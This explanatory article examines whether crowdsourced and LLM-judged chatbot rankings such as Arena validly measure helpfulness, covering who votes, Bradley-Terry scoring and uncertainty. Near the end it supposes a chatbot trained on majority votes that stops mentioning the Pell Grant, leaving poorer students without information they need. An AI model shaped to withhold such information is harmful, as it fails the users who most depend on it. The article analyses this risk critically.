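# Crowdsourced and LLM-judged benchmarks as measures of chatbot helpfulness

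## What these benchmarks measure and what makes a measure valid

A preference benchmark scores chatbots by whether people, or a language model acting as judge, prefer their answers. It has no fixed answer key. The best-known example is Arena, a public website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous chatbots and vote for one. Other preference benchmarks use a large language model (LLM) as the judge instead of visitors. This is the same kind of system that runs a chatbot, prompted to grade an answer or choose the better of two. AI developers widely cite the rankings, often as evidence that one chatbot is more helpful than another. Whether the rankings support that claim depends on what "helpful" means and whether the scores measure it.

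### One battle, judged twice

Arena calls a single comparison a battle. According to Arena's *How It Works*, a user types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, picks one answer, and then learns which models wrote them.

In an invented example, a tenant writes that her landlord is keeping her deposit because of scuffed paint, and asks whether he can do that. The first answer, four sentences long, explains that landlords generally cannot charge for ordinary wear, adds that the rules vary from place to place, and asks where she lives. The second answer fills a page, with headings. It states flatly that the landlord is breaking the law and ends with a letter threatening court. The tenant likes the letter and votes for the second answer. If she writes again, Arena draws two new models to respond, according to its *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026).

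An LLM judge would receive the tenant's question, the same two answers, and an instruction to decide which one helps the user more. It would return a verdict, usually with a short explanation. It might choose the second answer because it is more complete, or the first because it is more cautious. The judge cannot find out whether the letter worked, and the tenant does not yet know when she votes.

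Real battles can be just as hard to judge. Arena's founding paper, *Chatbot Arena* (2024), describes one between OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-13B-chat over a multiple-choice question. Both models answered correctly. GPT-4-Turbo gave a short answer, which suited the format, and Llama-2 explained its choice, so a reasonable voter could prefer either response.

### Why answer keys were not enough

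Most tests of language models work like school exams. The tester asks a fixed list of questions, often multiple-choice, and counts how many replies match an answer key. This method is cheap, and anyone can repeat it. But it does not work for the tenant's question, which has many acceptable answers that differ in length, tone and detail. A tester could use a key to check the central legal point, but not to rank two answers that both get that point right.

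Fixed question lists also circulate online and end up in the training data of new models, which can then score well by recalling the answers. Arena avoids this by having users write fresh prompts. Users then choose between two answers, which is much easier than scoring each out of ten. Arena's designers decided against scores because they saw no way to hold a large crowd of strangers to one grading standard.

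Voting is slow, however. By January 2024 Arena had collected about 8,000 votes per model on average, at a rate of one or two thousand a day across the whole site. An LLM judge can grade a model's answers as soon as the model exists. The Arena researchers helped to introduce this method in 2023 with MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions whose answers are graded by a model, and AlpacaEval used the same idea that year. In July 2026 Arena began to combine the two approaches by adding "AutoEval" scores to its leaderboards to rate new models while human votes accumulate.

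### Arena from 2023 to 2026

Arena began as a doctoral project at the University of California, Berkeley, within the research collective LMSYS, and started collecting votes in April 2023. By January 2024 it had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users on some 50 models. It moved to its own site, lmarena.ai, in September 2024; LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) gives independence and long-term growth as the reasons. The platform, by then a company known as LMArena, renamed itself Arena on 28 January 2026, when by its own count it had more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries.

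In *$100M in eight months* (June 2026), Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported more than 700 million conversations and 82 million votes. Those totals cover the entire platform, which also ranks systems for images, video, coding and search. The text leaderboard, which is the relevant one for chatbots, is based on far fewer votes. On 22 November 2026 it listed 427 models and 9,241,799 votes under the heading "Which model is the best at everyday chat?" Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, seven more than the runner-up. Arena calculates these points, called Arena scores, from the votes using the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model that gives each chatbot a single number for its strength.

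People use the ranking for more than choosing a chatbot. Developers test unreleased models on the site, and Arena had run more than 300 of these tests by April 2025. Arena also shares some of its users' feedback with developers, who can use it in developing their models. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, includes the Arena leaderboard in its chapter on technical performance as a measure of language generation.

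### Four things "helpful" can mean

Helpfulness was a goal of alignment research, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, before chatbots were ranked on it. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell and colleagues (2021) proposed to treat an assistant as aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless, a phrase that has remained in use. They expect a helpful assistant to make a clear and efficient attempt at the user's task, but also to ask for information it lacks and to redirect a request that rests on a misunderstanding. In the invented battle above, the answer that asked for missing information, namely where the tenant lives, lost.

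The word covers at least four different things, and the tenant's case separates them.

| Sense of "helpful" | In the tenant's case | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The user likes the answer at once | She prefers the page with the letter | Her vote |
| The answer is correct | The legal claim holds where she lives | A check against local law |
| The answer gets the task done | The landlord returns the deposit | Asking her some weeks later |
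| The answer serves her longer-term interests | She ends up better off, counting any court fees and the reference she needs for her next flat | Following her for months, and comparing her with similar tenants who had other advice |

A battle records the first of these directly, but it provides information about the other three only to the extent that users can spot errors and predict results, which is easier for a dinner recipe than for a legal threat. An LLM judge may be more accurate about the law than the tenant, but it also grades only the text of the answer, without information about what happens afterward.

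Arena has started to measure some of these things separately. In June 2026 it opened Agent Arena, for systems that carry out tasks in many steps. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Agent Arena uses signals from users' behaviour, such as file downloads, retries and expressions of disapproval. A download is better evidence of a finished task than a vote is, although the file may still contain mistakes. In July Arena launched a leaderboard that ranks models by factual accuracy as well as preference. None of the leaderboards Arena listed in November 2026 addresses users' longer-term interests.

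### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result, whether or not it measures the right thing. A benchmark that always picked the longer answer would be perfectly reliable, because recounting the words would give the same result, but it would be useless as a measure of helpfulness. Individual votes are much less reliable than word counts. When the Arena team asked graduate students to judge the same battles after checking the facts, two experts still disagreed on between 10% and 21% of them, mostly over prompts with no single right answer. Averaging thousands of votes removes much of this noise but does not correct for a tendency that most voters share, so Arena's large vote count is evidence that its results are reliable but little evidence that they measure helpfulness.

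Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what its users take it to measure, in this case helpfulness. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers needed a way to assess tests of traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. No single experiment establishes construct validity, so researchers gather several kinds of evidence, four of which matter most for chatbots.

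Evidence of content validity shows whether a test's tasks cover the use that the claim is about. Arena's early prompts were varied. Automatic sorting found 600 topic clusters, from poetry to medical queries, and the largest held only 1% of the prompts. The conversations were short, though, averaging 1.3 turns, so a ranking built from them is reasonable evidence about quick questions but poor evidence about an hour of tutoring. The founding paper's stated limitations also include a user base that probably consists mainly of hobbyists and researchers, and a focus on helpfulness that overlooks safety.

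Convergent evidence comes from comparing a measure with other good measures of the same quality. For Arena, the comparison was with experts' judgments. The team sampled 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and one of two weaker models, and had experts judge them without knowing which model had written which answer. Ordinary users agreed with an expert in 73% to 83% of cases, which *Chatbot Arena* treats as validation of the votes. The votes do converge with expert judgment, but less than these percentages suggest, because some agreement would occur by chance. Against Llama-2-13B, GPT-4-Turbo won 81% of the users' votes and 89% of the first expert's. Leaving ties aside, two people who voted at those rates without reading the answers would agree about 75% of the time, and the actual agreement was 72.8%. The result against the closer rival, GPT-3.5-Turbo, is more encouraging, because users agreed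 with the second expert in 83% of cases, where blind voting would give about 71%. The team attributed most of the gap between users and experts to users who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors, so votes are weakest on the second sense of "helpful".

Discriminant evidence shows that a score is distinct from things it should not measure. For chatbots, these include an answer's length, layout and position on the screen. In May 2026, Arena began to count votes from battles that it had inserted into ordinary one-to-one chats, and found that voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left. They also favoured models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each tendency to its statistical model to remove both from the ratings. An answer's position does not make it more helpful, so the preference for the left is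 evidence against using the raw votes to measure helpfulness. The correction removes these biases only as far as the added terms capture them.

Predictive evidence shows whether the score forecasts outcomes outside the test. If the ranking measures helpfulness in the fuller senses, tenants who consult the top-ranked chatbot should recover more deposits than tenants who consult the one ranked fiftieth, and students who revise with the top-ranked chatbot should do better in an exam they take without it. This is the most direct evidence of whether a chatbot benefits anyone, but it is also the most expensive to collect, because someone has to track the users after the chat ends.

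### What benchmark authors do about validity

Evidence that LLM benchmarks are valid is often weak. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 LLM benchmarks from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. They started with 46,114 articles published up to 2024 and kept the 2,189 whose title or abstract contained "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model". A language model narrowed these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers chose the final 445 and answered 21 questions about each.

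Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure. The reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, meaning that the term had many possible definitions or no clear one. These figures imply that only about four benchmarks in ten rested on a definition that most researchers would accept. Alignment benchmarks did poorly on this point because they often target qualities such as "harmlessness". Just over half of the articles (53.4%) offered any evidence of construct validity, and 35.2% compared their benchmark with others of the same kind. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the rest cannot tell whether one model's lead over another is due to chance.

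Some of these figures are less reliable than they look, because one reviewer coded most of the articles alone and agreement was moderate on the 46 that two people coded. After correction for chance, it averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect. This matters more for judgment calls such as "contested" than for whether an article reports a statistical test.

Preference benchmarks also made up a small part of the sample. Four-fifths of the articles scored at least some answers by exact matching against a key, while 17.1% used an LLM judge and 13.0% used human ratings. Arena probably fell outside the search, because the word "benchmark" appears in neither the title nor the abstract of its founding paper. It would have met the standard for statistics, since it has always published confidence intervals with its scores. It would have had more trouble defining what it measures, because it tells voters to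 "decide which answer best fits your needs" and leaves each of them to work out what that means.

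## Whose questions and whose votes are counted

Because Arena lets voters decide which answer fits their needs, its scores depend on who votes and what they ask. A tenant in a dispute with her landlord and a programmer trying out a new model want different things from a chatbot, and whichever group votes more often has more influence on the ranking. Arena does not recruit its voters or set their questions, so the mix of voters and questions depends on who finds the site useful and on the rules for which battles count.

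### From a visit to a counted vote

Anyone can use leading models for free on Arena, and in return the site collects their questions and votes. *Chatbot Arena* analyses votes from early users, who contributed fewer than three conversations each on average. Arena's *FAQ* lists enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and "everyday users" among today's participants, but does not give the size of each group.

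After a visitor types a question, Arena's software draws two models. In the original design, the draw favoured pairs for which one more vote would most improve precision. A pair's chance of being drawn was proportional to that improvement, s/√n − s/√(n+1), where *n* is the number of battles the pair had already had and *s* is the estimated standard deviation of their results. Given the same *s*, a pair with 100 battles was about a thousand times as likely to be drawn as a pair with 10,000. This concentrated votes on new models and close rivals. In a simulation based on past votes, estimating win rates to the same precision took 4,400 votes with this rule and 6,800 with random draws.

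Under Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, public models typically have equal chances of being drawn for a battle, with adjustments for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience". An earlier version, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), gave extra battles for new and leading models as an example of such an adjustment. Every battle must include at least one publicly available model, and at least 20% of battles must be between public models only, so up to 80% can involve an unreleased one. Arena weights the votes to offset uneven draws and says that this keeps the scores unbiased, although *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticises unequal sampling of different providers' models. The weighting does not correct for who voted or what they asked.

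A visitor who cannot choose after the first pair of answers can continue the conversation, declare a tie, or mark both answers as bad. Arena counts only votes cast before it reveals the models' names. It also excludes votes from its "Side by Side" mode, in which users pick the two models themselves.

Since May 2026 the ranking has also included battles inserted into one-to-one chats. Arena converts 10% of these chats into battles, which it says start with earlier conversation as context and involve longer, harder prompts and more coding. This changed both the questions behind the ranking and the number of votes, so a model's score can move slightly even if the model stays the same.

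Arena also removes some votes. The original system discarded conversations that contained the name of a model or its developer, since these could reveal which model had written an answer. A moderation tool flagged another 3% of requests as unsafe. The researchers also tested a way to detect anomalous users by comparing each person's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models. They tested it on 25 users whose prompts were repetitive or meaningless, such as "hi" a hundred times, and on 25 ordinary users. At one setting, it caught 13 of the anomalous users and wrongly flagged one ordinary user. A more sensitive setting caught 21 but wrongly flagged eight. Because the method flags people who vote differently from the crowd, it can also catch sincere voters with unusual tastes.

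### What visitors ask

The early conversations covered more than 100 languages, but 77% were in English and 5% in Chinese. Every other language had less than 2%, or fewer than 4,900 battles, which is under 200 for each of the about 50 models. Arena has grown almost fortyfold since then, so it can now rank models separately in languages for which it originally had too little data.

On 22 November 2026, Arena's "Software & IT Services" category held 3,086,586 text votes, a third of the total. That is a high share for a board that Arena presents as a ranking for everyday chat, and it affects the results because gaps between models vary by topic.

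A model's win rate can change with the mix of prompts even when the models stay the same. "Chatbot Arena: An Open Platform for Evaluating LLMs by Human Preference" compares OpenAI's GPT-4 with Meta's Llama-2-70B on 30 prompts from each of several topics, using an LLM judge. GPT-4 won 96.7% of comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53.3% on film recommendations. If prompts were split evenly between these two topics, its overall win rate would be 75%. If one in ten were about programming and the rest about films, it would be 58%.

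Some prompts on Chatbot Arena are tests. "Chatbot Arena: An Open Platform for Evaluating LLMs by Human Preference" describes its expected users as "eager to experiment with and evaluate the latest LLMs", and people like that often type a riddle or a trick question to see whether the model fails. A visitor who already knows the answer can spot a mistake that someone who needed the answer would miss. But the visitor has no use for the answer, so the vote is weak evidence of whether it would help someone who did. Sorting prompts by topic cannot separate tests from real requests, since a word puzzle typed as a test looks the same as one from a child's homework. Popular test questions can also be overrepresented, because unless Arena removes duplicates, a riddle that circulates among hobbyists counts once for every visitor who pastes it in.

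Long projects are probably the largest gap in coverage. Most early conversations were short, and a user who votes partway through a project gets two new models for the next step. Agent Arena covers some longer tasks, and battles inserted into one-to-one chats include more context. But a vote on the text board still compares two answers at a single point in a conversation.

Arena recommends that users leave out sensitive information, because it may share conversations with model developers and in public research datasets after removing identifying details. The recommendation is sensible, but it discourages people from asking about an illness, a debt or a marriage in enough detail to get useful personal advice. Arena also lacks questions and votes from people who would never visit a site for comparing AI models, and they may include many of the chatbots' ordinary users.

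### What changes when researchers choose the voters

Two studies recruited their voters deliberately and recorded who they were. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) paid 1,500 English-speaking participants, born in 75 countries, to talk to 21 models in late 2023. The sample included groups of at least 300 people in the UK and the US, roughly matched to the census. The researchers asked each participant to hold two conversations on any subject, two about their values, and two about something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers told the models to answer in 50 words or fewer so that length would not sway the ratings.

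The rankings varied with both the participants and the subject of conversation. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than it did overall, a small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, did well in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones, while Anthropic's Claude 2 did the opposite. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since random samples of 100 participants were too noisy to separate the top ten models clearly.

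Kirk and colleagues also applied their ranking method to Arena data and found that OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than on Arena. They suggest that the prompts, participants or incentives could explain the difference. Subject matter probably doesn't fully explain why people disagree, because participants who wrote nearly identical prompts still preferred different answers. In one such group, fourteen participants, seven religious and seven not, asked some version of "Does God exist?" Even the most popular model in the US sample had only a 45% chance of receiving a participant's top rating when it appeared with three others.

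PRISM's models are now obsolete, but a larger study has repeated the exercise with newer ones. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports results from HUMAINE, a benchmark run by Prolific, which recruits paid research participants. The study covered 28 models and 23,404 people in the UK and the US, recruited in 22 groups defined by country combined with age, ethnicity or political affiliation. Each participant chose a subject and sent the same messages to two anonymous models for at least three turns, with a median of six. They then compared the models on four qualities and named an overall winner. The researchers weighted the results to match census data.

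Model rankings varied most by age. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age, but fifth among Americans and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall and among older participants in both countries. An average shift of 2.8 places out of 28 is moderate, and part of it may be noise, because the scores of many lower-ranked models were too close to separate.

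The age gap may reflect differences in what older and younger people asked about rather than in their tastes in answers. Participants chose their own subjects, and the statistical model adjusts for demographic group but not for subject. The distinction matters to a developer who wants to know what to change, but hardly to someone choosing a chatbot for older users, since those users will also choose their own questions.

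Rankings can differ much more between HUMAINE and Arena than between age groups. In HUMAINE, Magistral Medium was in the group just below the top two, alongside xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. On Arena's board of 22 November 2026, a preview version of Grok 3 ranks 158th and Grok 4 160th, while Magistral Medium ranks 293rd. The two benchmarks differ in their voters, conversation lengths and statistical adjustments, so the gap could have several causes. Their questions are also very different. Petrova and colleagues had an LLM classify the HUMAINE conversations and found that 71.5% were requests for information and 10.5% for personal advice, with health the most common subject.

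### Scale AI's rival leaderboard

Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data to AI developers, launched SEAL Showdown, a competitor to Arena, in September 2025. Gu (2025), in *Introducing SEAL Showdown*, argues that popular leaderboards rely on hobbyists and that their operators usually know little about who is voting. Showdown's voters are contributors to Scale's Outlier platform, whose country, age, language, education and profession Scale can check. According to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025), they are not paid to vote but get free access to models that can cost hundreds of dollars a month.

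The comparisons take place during the contributors' own chats. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), the chat app occasionally prompts users to compare their current model with another model whose name is hidden. Users can decline before seeing either answer. After the vote, the app reveals the names and the conversation continues from the winning answer. This captures questions from ordinary use, although users have already chosen one of the two models.

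Showdown's users are more varied than AI hobbyists but not representative of the public. Their median age is 31, only 7.4% are 55 or older, and 88.6% have been to college. About a third are in Asia and a quarter in North America. Coding accounts for 12.4% of their prompts. About 60% of users took part in three or fewer comparisons, so a small group of enthusiasts does not dominate the results.

The table compares the tied ranks on the first Showdown list with those on LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* from about four weeks later. The last column comes from a longer Scale AI list of 26 models, many of them newer.

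| Model | Arena, October 2025 | Showdown, September 2025 | Showdown, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 1 | 3 | 14 |
| o3 | 2 | 9 | 22 |
| GPT-5 (reasoning version) | 2 | not listed | 24 |
| GPT-5 Chat | below the top nine entries | 1 | 8 |

The disagreement over Gemini comes mostly from how Showdown adjusts its ratings rather than from who votes. Showdown uses style control, which estimates ratings as if competing answers had the same length and formatting, and also adjusts for loading time. Without these adjustments, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first on Showdown too. By March 2026, it was ahead of GPT-5 Chat and both versions of Claude Opus 4.1 even on the published list, which includes the adjustments. However, Scale had by then replaced the preview version of Gemini that it tested first.

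The ranking of OpenAI's o3 is harder to explain. It was ninth on Showdown with or without the adjustments, and was still behind most of its contemporaries in March. Scale points out that o3 often returned plain text without formatting, which users disliked. Correcting for formatting alone lifted o3 to fifth, but the full set of corrections returned it to ninth. Yet o3 came first on SciArena, a leaderboard where researchers voted on answers to scientific questions. Ai2, the research institute that reported the result, counted 3,919 votes from 1,693 users, who found o3's answers more detailed and more to the point. GPT-5's reasoning version also did better on Arena than on Showdown, though Arena tested it at a higher reasoning setting.

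For the 13 models on Showdown's first list, the rank correlation with Arena's November 2026 board is about 0.45, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 no relationship. The 14-month gap between the lists may explain some of the difference. The two rankings of people's preferences are still clearly related, but a reader could choose a different model depending on which one they used.

Scale has a commercial interest in this contest. OODA Loop's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* notes that Scale had lost customers and announced job cuts since Meta, which develops its own models, invested $14.3 billion in it. The article adds that Showdown could broaden Scale's influence. Scale also benefits if developers believe they need data from verified contributors. Its first list showed no obvious sign of favouring Meta, whose Llama 4 Maverick came second to last. Arena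 sells evaluations to AI developers and Prolific sells access to participants, so each organisation profits if people trust its choice of voters.

### What volunteers add and what reweighting can repair

Recruiting participants solves some problems but creates others, because someone paid to chat for 15 minutes has to think of a subject and may not care about the answer. Prolific used an LLM to watch for low effort and removed fewer than 1.6% of participants after repeated warnings, but a real need for the answer is harder to detect than effort. Many of Arena's volunteers already have a question and can tell whether the answer suits their purpose. They also supply new questions every day. LMArena, as the company then called itself, described its anonymous battles, changing prompts and rotating users as a way to reduce bias and reflect real use. This is a good argument against fixed question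 lists, but it does not show that the users are typical.

Arena's category rankings also let readers choose which kinds of questions count. A programmer can look at the software category, where Claude Opus 4.7 with high reasoning ranked fifth in November 2026, compared with tenth overall. Someone who mostly writes in French can consult *compar:IA* (2026), an arena run by the French government to collect prompts and preferences in French. According to its documentation, the user population, the prompts and self-selection influence the results, so its ranking is indicative rather than definitive.

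Reweighting by user works the same way, provided that the benchmark has data on who its users are. If people aged 55 and over cast 7.4% of Showdown's votes, matching their share of its users, an analyst who wanted them to count for a third of the total would have to give each of their votes about six times the weight of anyone else's. The result would be noisier because it would depend heavily on a small group. The analyst would also have to assume that older people who contribute to Outlier resemble those who do not. If the contributors are unusually educated or comfortable with technology, the extra weight makes those traits more influential too.

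Even perfectly weighted votes would produce an average, which may suit few of the voters. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) assumes that each user has their own ranking of models, and examines whether a single leaderboard fairly ranks the models that a large enough subgroup collectively prefers. A method that did so could protect the preferences of a minority of Arena's voters, but not those of a group that never votes.

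Participants in HUMAINE declared a tie in 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety, but in only 10% when asked to pick an overall winner. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may be similarly safe, or that open-ended chats seldom raise the issues that would reveal a difference. If the second explanation is right, giving those chats more weight would not help. Researchers would have to set up conversations in which a model could give dangerous advice or mishandle a sensitive subject, and ask people to compare the models' responses.

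## How votes become a rating

Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, to turn votes on pairs of chatbots into a single ranking. The model uses the difference between two chatbots' strengths to predict how often one will beat the other.

### From a score gap to a win rate

Arena's scale imitates chess ratings. If R_A and R_B are the scores of chatbots A and B, then

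P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Two chatbots with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning a battle. A lead of 10 points raises the leader's win rate to about 51.4%, a lead of 50 points to 57.1%, and a lead of 100 points to 64.0%. At 400 points, the lower-rated chatbot still wins about one battle in eleven.

Differences near the top of the board are therefore small in practice. On 22 November 2026, Arena's leader was seven points ahead of the runner-up, which the formula implied would give it 51 wins in every 100 battles against that chatbot. The chatbot in fifteenth place, 34 points behind the leader, would have won about 45 of every 100 against it.

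The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 points to every score would leave every prediction the same. Arena therefore has to fix the scale by convention. According to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), Arena multiplied the fitted strengths by 400, added 1,000, and then shifted all the scores so that Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, had a score of 1,114.

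### Fitting the scores

Arena estimates the strengths by logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Each battle becomes a row of data containing the result, a 1 in one chatbot's column, a −1 in its opponent's and a 0 in every other chatbot's. The software then finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable.

If there are only two chatbots and A wins 64 of 100 battles, A's score is about 100 points higher than B's. With more chatbots, each score has to fit all of that chatbot's battles at once. With the best-fitting scores, the formula predicts as many wins for each chatbot, given the opponents it faced, as it actually had. A chatbot therefore gets a higher score for the same number of wins if its opponents were stronger.

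The 427 models on the November board form 90,951 possible pairs, so its 9.2 million votes average about 100 per pair. Visitors have never compared many of these pairs, because one model was removed from the site before the other was added. The Bradley-Terry model can still predict the results of these missing comparisons. If A leads B by 50 points and B leads C by 50, it predicts that A will beat C 64% of the time, even if no visitor has compared them.

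The basic model has no ties. According to Huang and colleagues, Arena handled them by counting every win or loss twice and every tie as one win and one loss. If A wins 50 of 100 battles against B, loses 30 and ties 20, this method gives A 60% of the wins and a lead of 70 points. Without the ties, A would have 50 wins out of 80, or 62.5%, and a lead of 89 points. Counting ties therefore narrows the gaps between scores. Arena also publishes a ranking that excludes ties, and in a late-2026 version the leader was 36 points ahead of one Google model, compared with 29 on the main board.

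Until December 2023, Arena used the Elo system from chess, which updates ratings after every game. The winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the win was a surprise. Under a common setting, two chatbots that start level exchange 16 points when one of them wins. If A wins their first battle and B wins the second, B ends up about three points ahead, because it was the underdog when it won. If the order is reversed, A ends up ahead. The Bradley-Terry model uses all the votes at once and rates the two chatbots equally in both cases.

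Giving recent games more influence makes sense for chess players, who improve and decline. A released chatbot usually stays the same, so an old vote is as informative as a new one. *Chatbot Arena* gives better statistical estimation as the reason for the switch. University of Michigan researchers compared several ranking systems and also found that Elo's results depended heavily on its settings, according to Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025).

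The Michigan team also found that the Bradley-Terry method was accurate only when every model had a similar number of comparisons, and warned that a new model with few battles could look stronger than it was. The team got its most consistent results from Glicko, a rating system used in e-sports. Arena compares some pairs of models more often than others. To offset this, it gives more weight to battles between models that have met less often, but weighting cannot replace missing votes. It also makes the scores less certain, as Arena acknowledged when it improved the weighting in July 2025.

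### From uncertain scores to ranks

Arena publishes each score with a confidence interval, which indicates how much the score might change if a similar crowd cast new votes. It used to calculate these intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing random samples from the existing votes and refitting the scores to each one. In July 2025 it switched to a formula that gives nearly the same intervals with far less computing. According to *Chatbot Arena*, such intervals can remain valid in large samples even if real win rates don't follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. The intervals account for chance variation but not for biases that most voters share.

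The width of a score's 95% interval depends mainly on the chatbot's number of votes, *n*. If its battles are evenly matched, the interval extends roughly 680/√*n* points to either side of the score, so halving the interval takes four times as many votes. With 4,273 votes this gives about ±10, which matches the published interval for the leader in the table below. On one of Arena's narrower rankings, where the leader had only 605 votes, the leader's interval was ±25.

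The table shows the top four places in a late-2026 version of Arena's text leaderboard.

| Rank | Developer | Votes | Score | Interval | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google | 4,273 | 1,526 ± 10 | 1,516 to 1,536 | 1–3 |
| 2 | Google | 20,779 | 1,522 ± 5 | 1,517 to 1,527 | 1–3 |
| 3 | Meta | 12,696 | 1,511 ± 6 | 1,505 to 1,517 | 1–8 |
| 4 | Anthropic | 15,793 | 1,507 ± 6 | 1,501 to 1,513 | 3–10 |

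The first column ranks models by score. Arena shows the uncertainty in this rank with a rank spread, the range from the best to the worst rank a model could have. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own.

The third-placed model's interval extends up to 1,517, and the leader's begins at 1,516. No other model's interval lies entirely above the third-placed model's, so that model could rank as high as first. Seven other models have intervals that reach above its lower end (one by less than the rounding in the published figures), so it could rank as low as eighth. By Arena's rule, the ratings do not separate first place from third. Under Arena's previous rule, which gave every model its best possible rank, the top three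 models would have shared first place.

Two models can still differ when their intervals overlap. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the uncertainty in their difference is √(10² + 6²), or about 12 points. The 15-point gap between first and third is larger than that, so someone who had planned in advance to compare only these two models could conclude that the leader was better. But a reader who picks them because of their ranks is choosing from hundreds of models, a few of which will have high scores partly by luck. *Chatbot Arena* notes that such ranks formally require wider intervals, to allow for the many comparisons. The four-point gap between first and second is too small to show a difference with either the ordinary or the wider intervals.

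Arena also considers two models tied if their rank spreads overlap, which is a looser test than whether their intervals overlap. The spreads of the first and fourth models both include third place, so they count as tied, even though the first model's interval lies entirely above the fourth's.

### What the model assumes

The first assumption is that one number can describe a chatbot's strength. GPT-4's win rates against Llama-2-70B, discussed earlier, are a counterexample. On Arena's scale, they correspond to a lead of about 585 points on programming games but only 23 on films. The overall score averages such figures. Arena can fit separate scores for each category, or add terms to the regression for features such as an answer's length, but those scores are averages too.

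The statistical model also treats votes from different years as equally good evidence about the same strengths. That is reasonable for the chatbots if their developers leave them unchanged, but the visitors and their prompts change. A chatbot that left the site in 2024 never faced the harder battles that Arena began to insert into one-to-one chats in 2026. Comparing it with a current chatbot requires a chain of opponents, each of which met the next under somewhat different conditions. Removing chatbots from the site can weaken or break such chains.

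A third assumption is that there are no cycles. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model would rate all three as equal and predict 50% for every pair, which is wrong in each case. LLM judges can also produce such cycles. *Chatbot Arena* sketches an alternative that averages the results over every chain of battles leading to a model and does not require a consistent order. LMArena calculates the public rankings with its open-source software, *Arena-Rank*, which uses the Bradley-Terry model and an extension that accounts for features such as style.

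### What averaging hides

Even with only two options and a perfect fit, a score can hide how people disagree. If 60% of users always prefer short answers and 40% always prefer long ones, a chatbot that writes short answers will win 60% of its battles against one that writes long answers, and will lead by about 70 points. The lead would be the same if all users were alike and each picked the short answer 60% of the time, depending on the question or their mood.

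These situations call for different decisions. The higher-scoring chatbot is consistently the worse choice for two in five users in the first situation, but the better choice for everyone in the second. An analyst could tell the situations apart from repeated votes by the same people, but not from the scores or from data in which each person votes once.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the data, such as who is voting. They study reward models, which learn from recorded human preferences to give an answer a single score, and which developers commonly fit with the same formula. They prove that if every pair is equally likely to be compared and the data are unlimited, the fitted scores rank the options by Borda count, which is an option's average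 chance of beating the others. Arena's weighting is meant to imitate equal numbers of battles between all pairs, so the result should apply approximately to its rankings, except where pairs have never met.

Ranking chatbots by average win rate can put one in first place even though most users prefer another. Suppose that 60% of users rank three chatbots in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each rival in 60% of battles, so its average is 60%. B beats A in 40% of battles and C in all of them, so its average is 70%, and B comes first. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these results puts B about 53 points ahead of A, which implies that B beats A 58% of the time, although it actually does so 40% of the time. If C were removed, A would lead B by 70 points, even though no user had changed their mind about either.

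B should arguably be ranked first. Nobody ranks it last, whereas 40% of users rank A last, so B is the safer choice for someone who doesn't know which group they belong to. But that person would need to know that the groups exist, which they can't learn from the scores alone.

Votes also don't record how much a choice matters to the voter. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal grant for low-income students. If the developer trains the chatbot on users' votes, it mentions the grant less often. The majority gains a little, while poorer students lose information they need to work out how to pay for college. If 80% of users prefer answers that leave out the grant, those answers lead by about 240 points, whether the other 20% were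 mildly annoyed or missed their chance to go to college.

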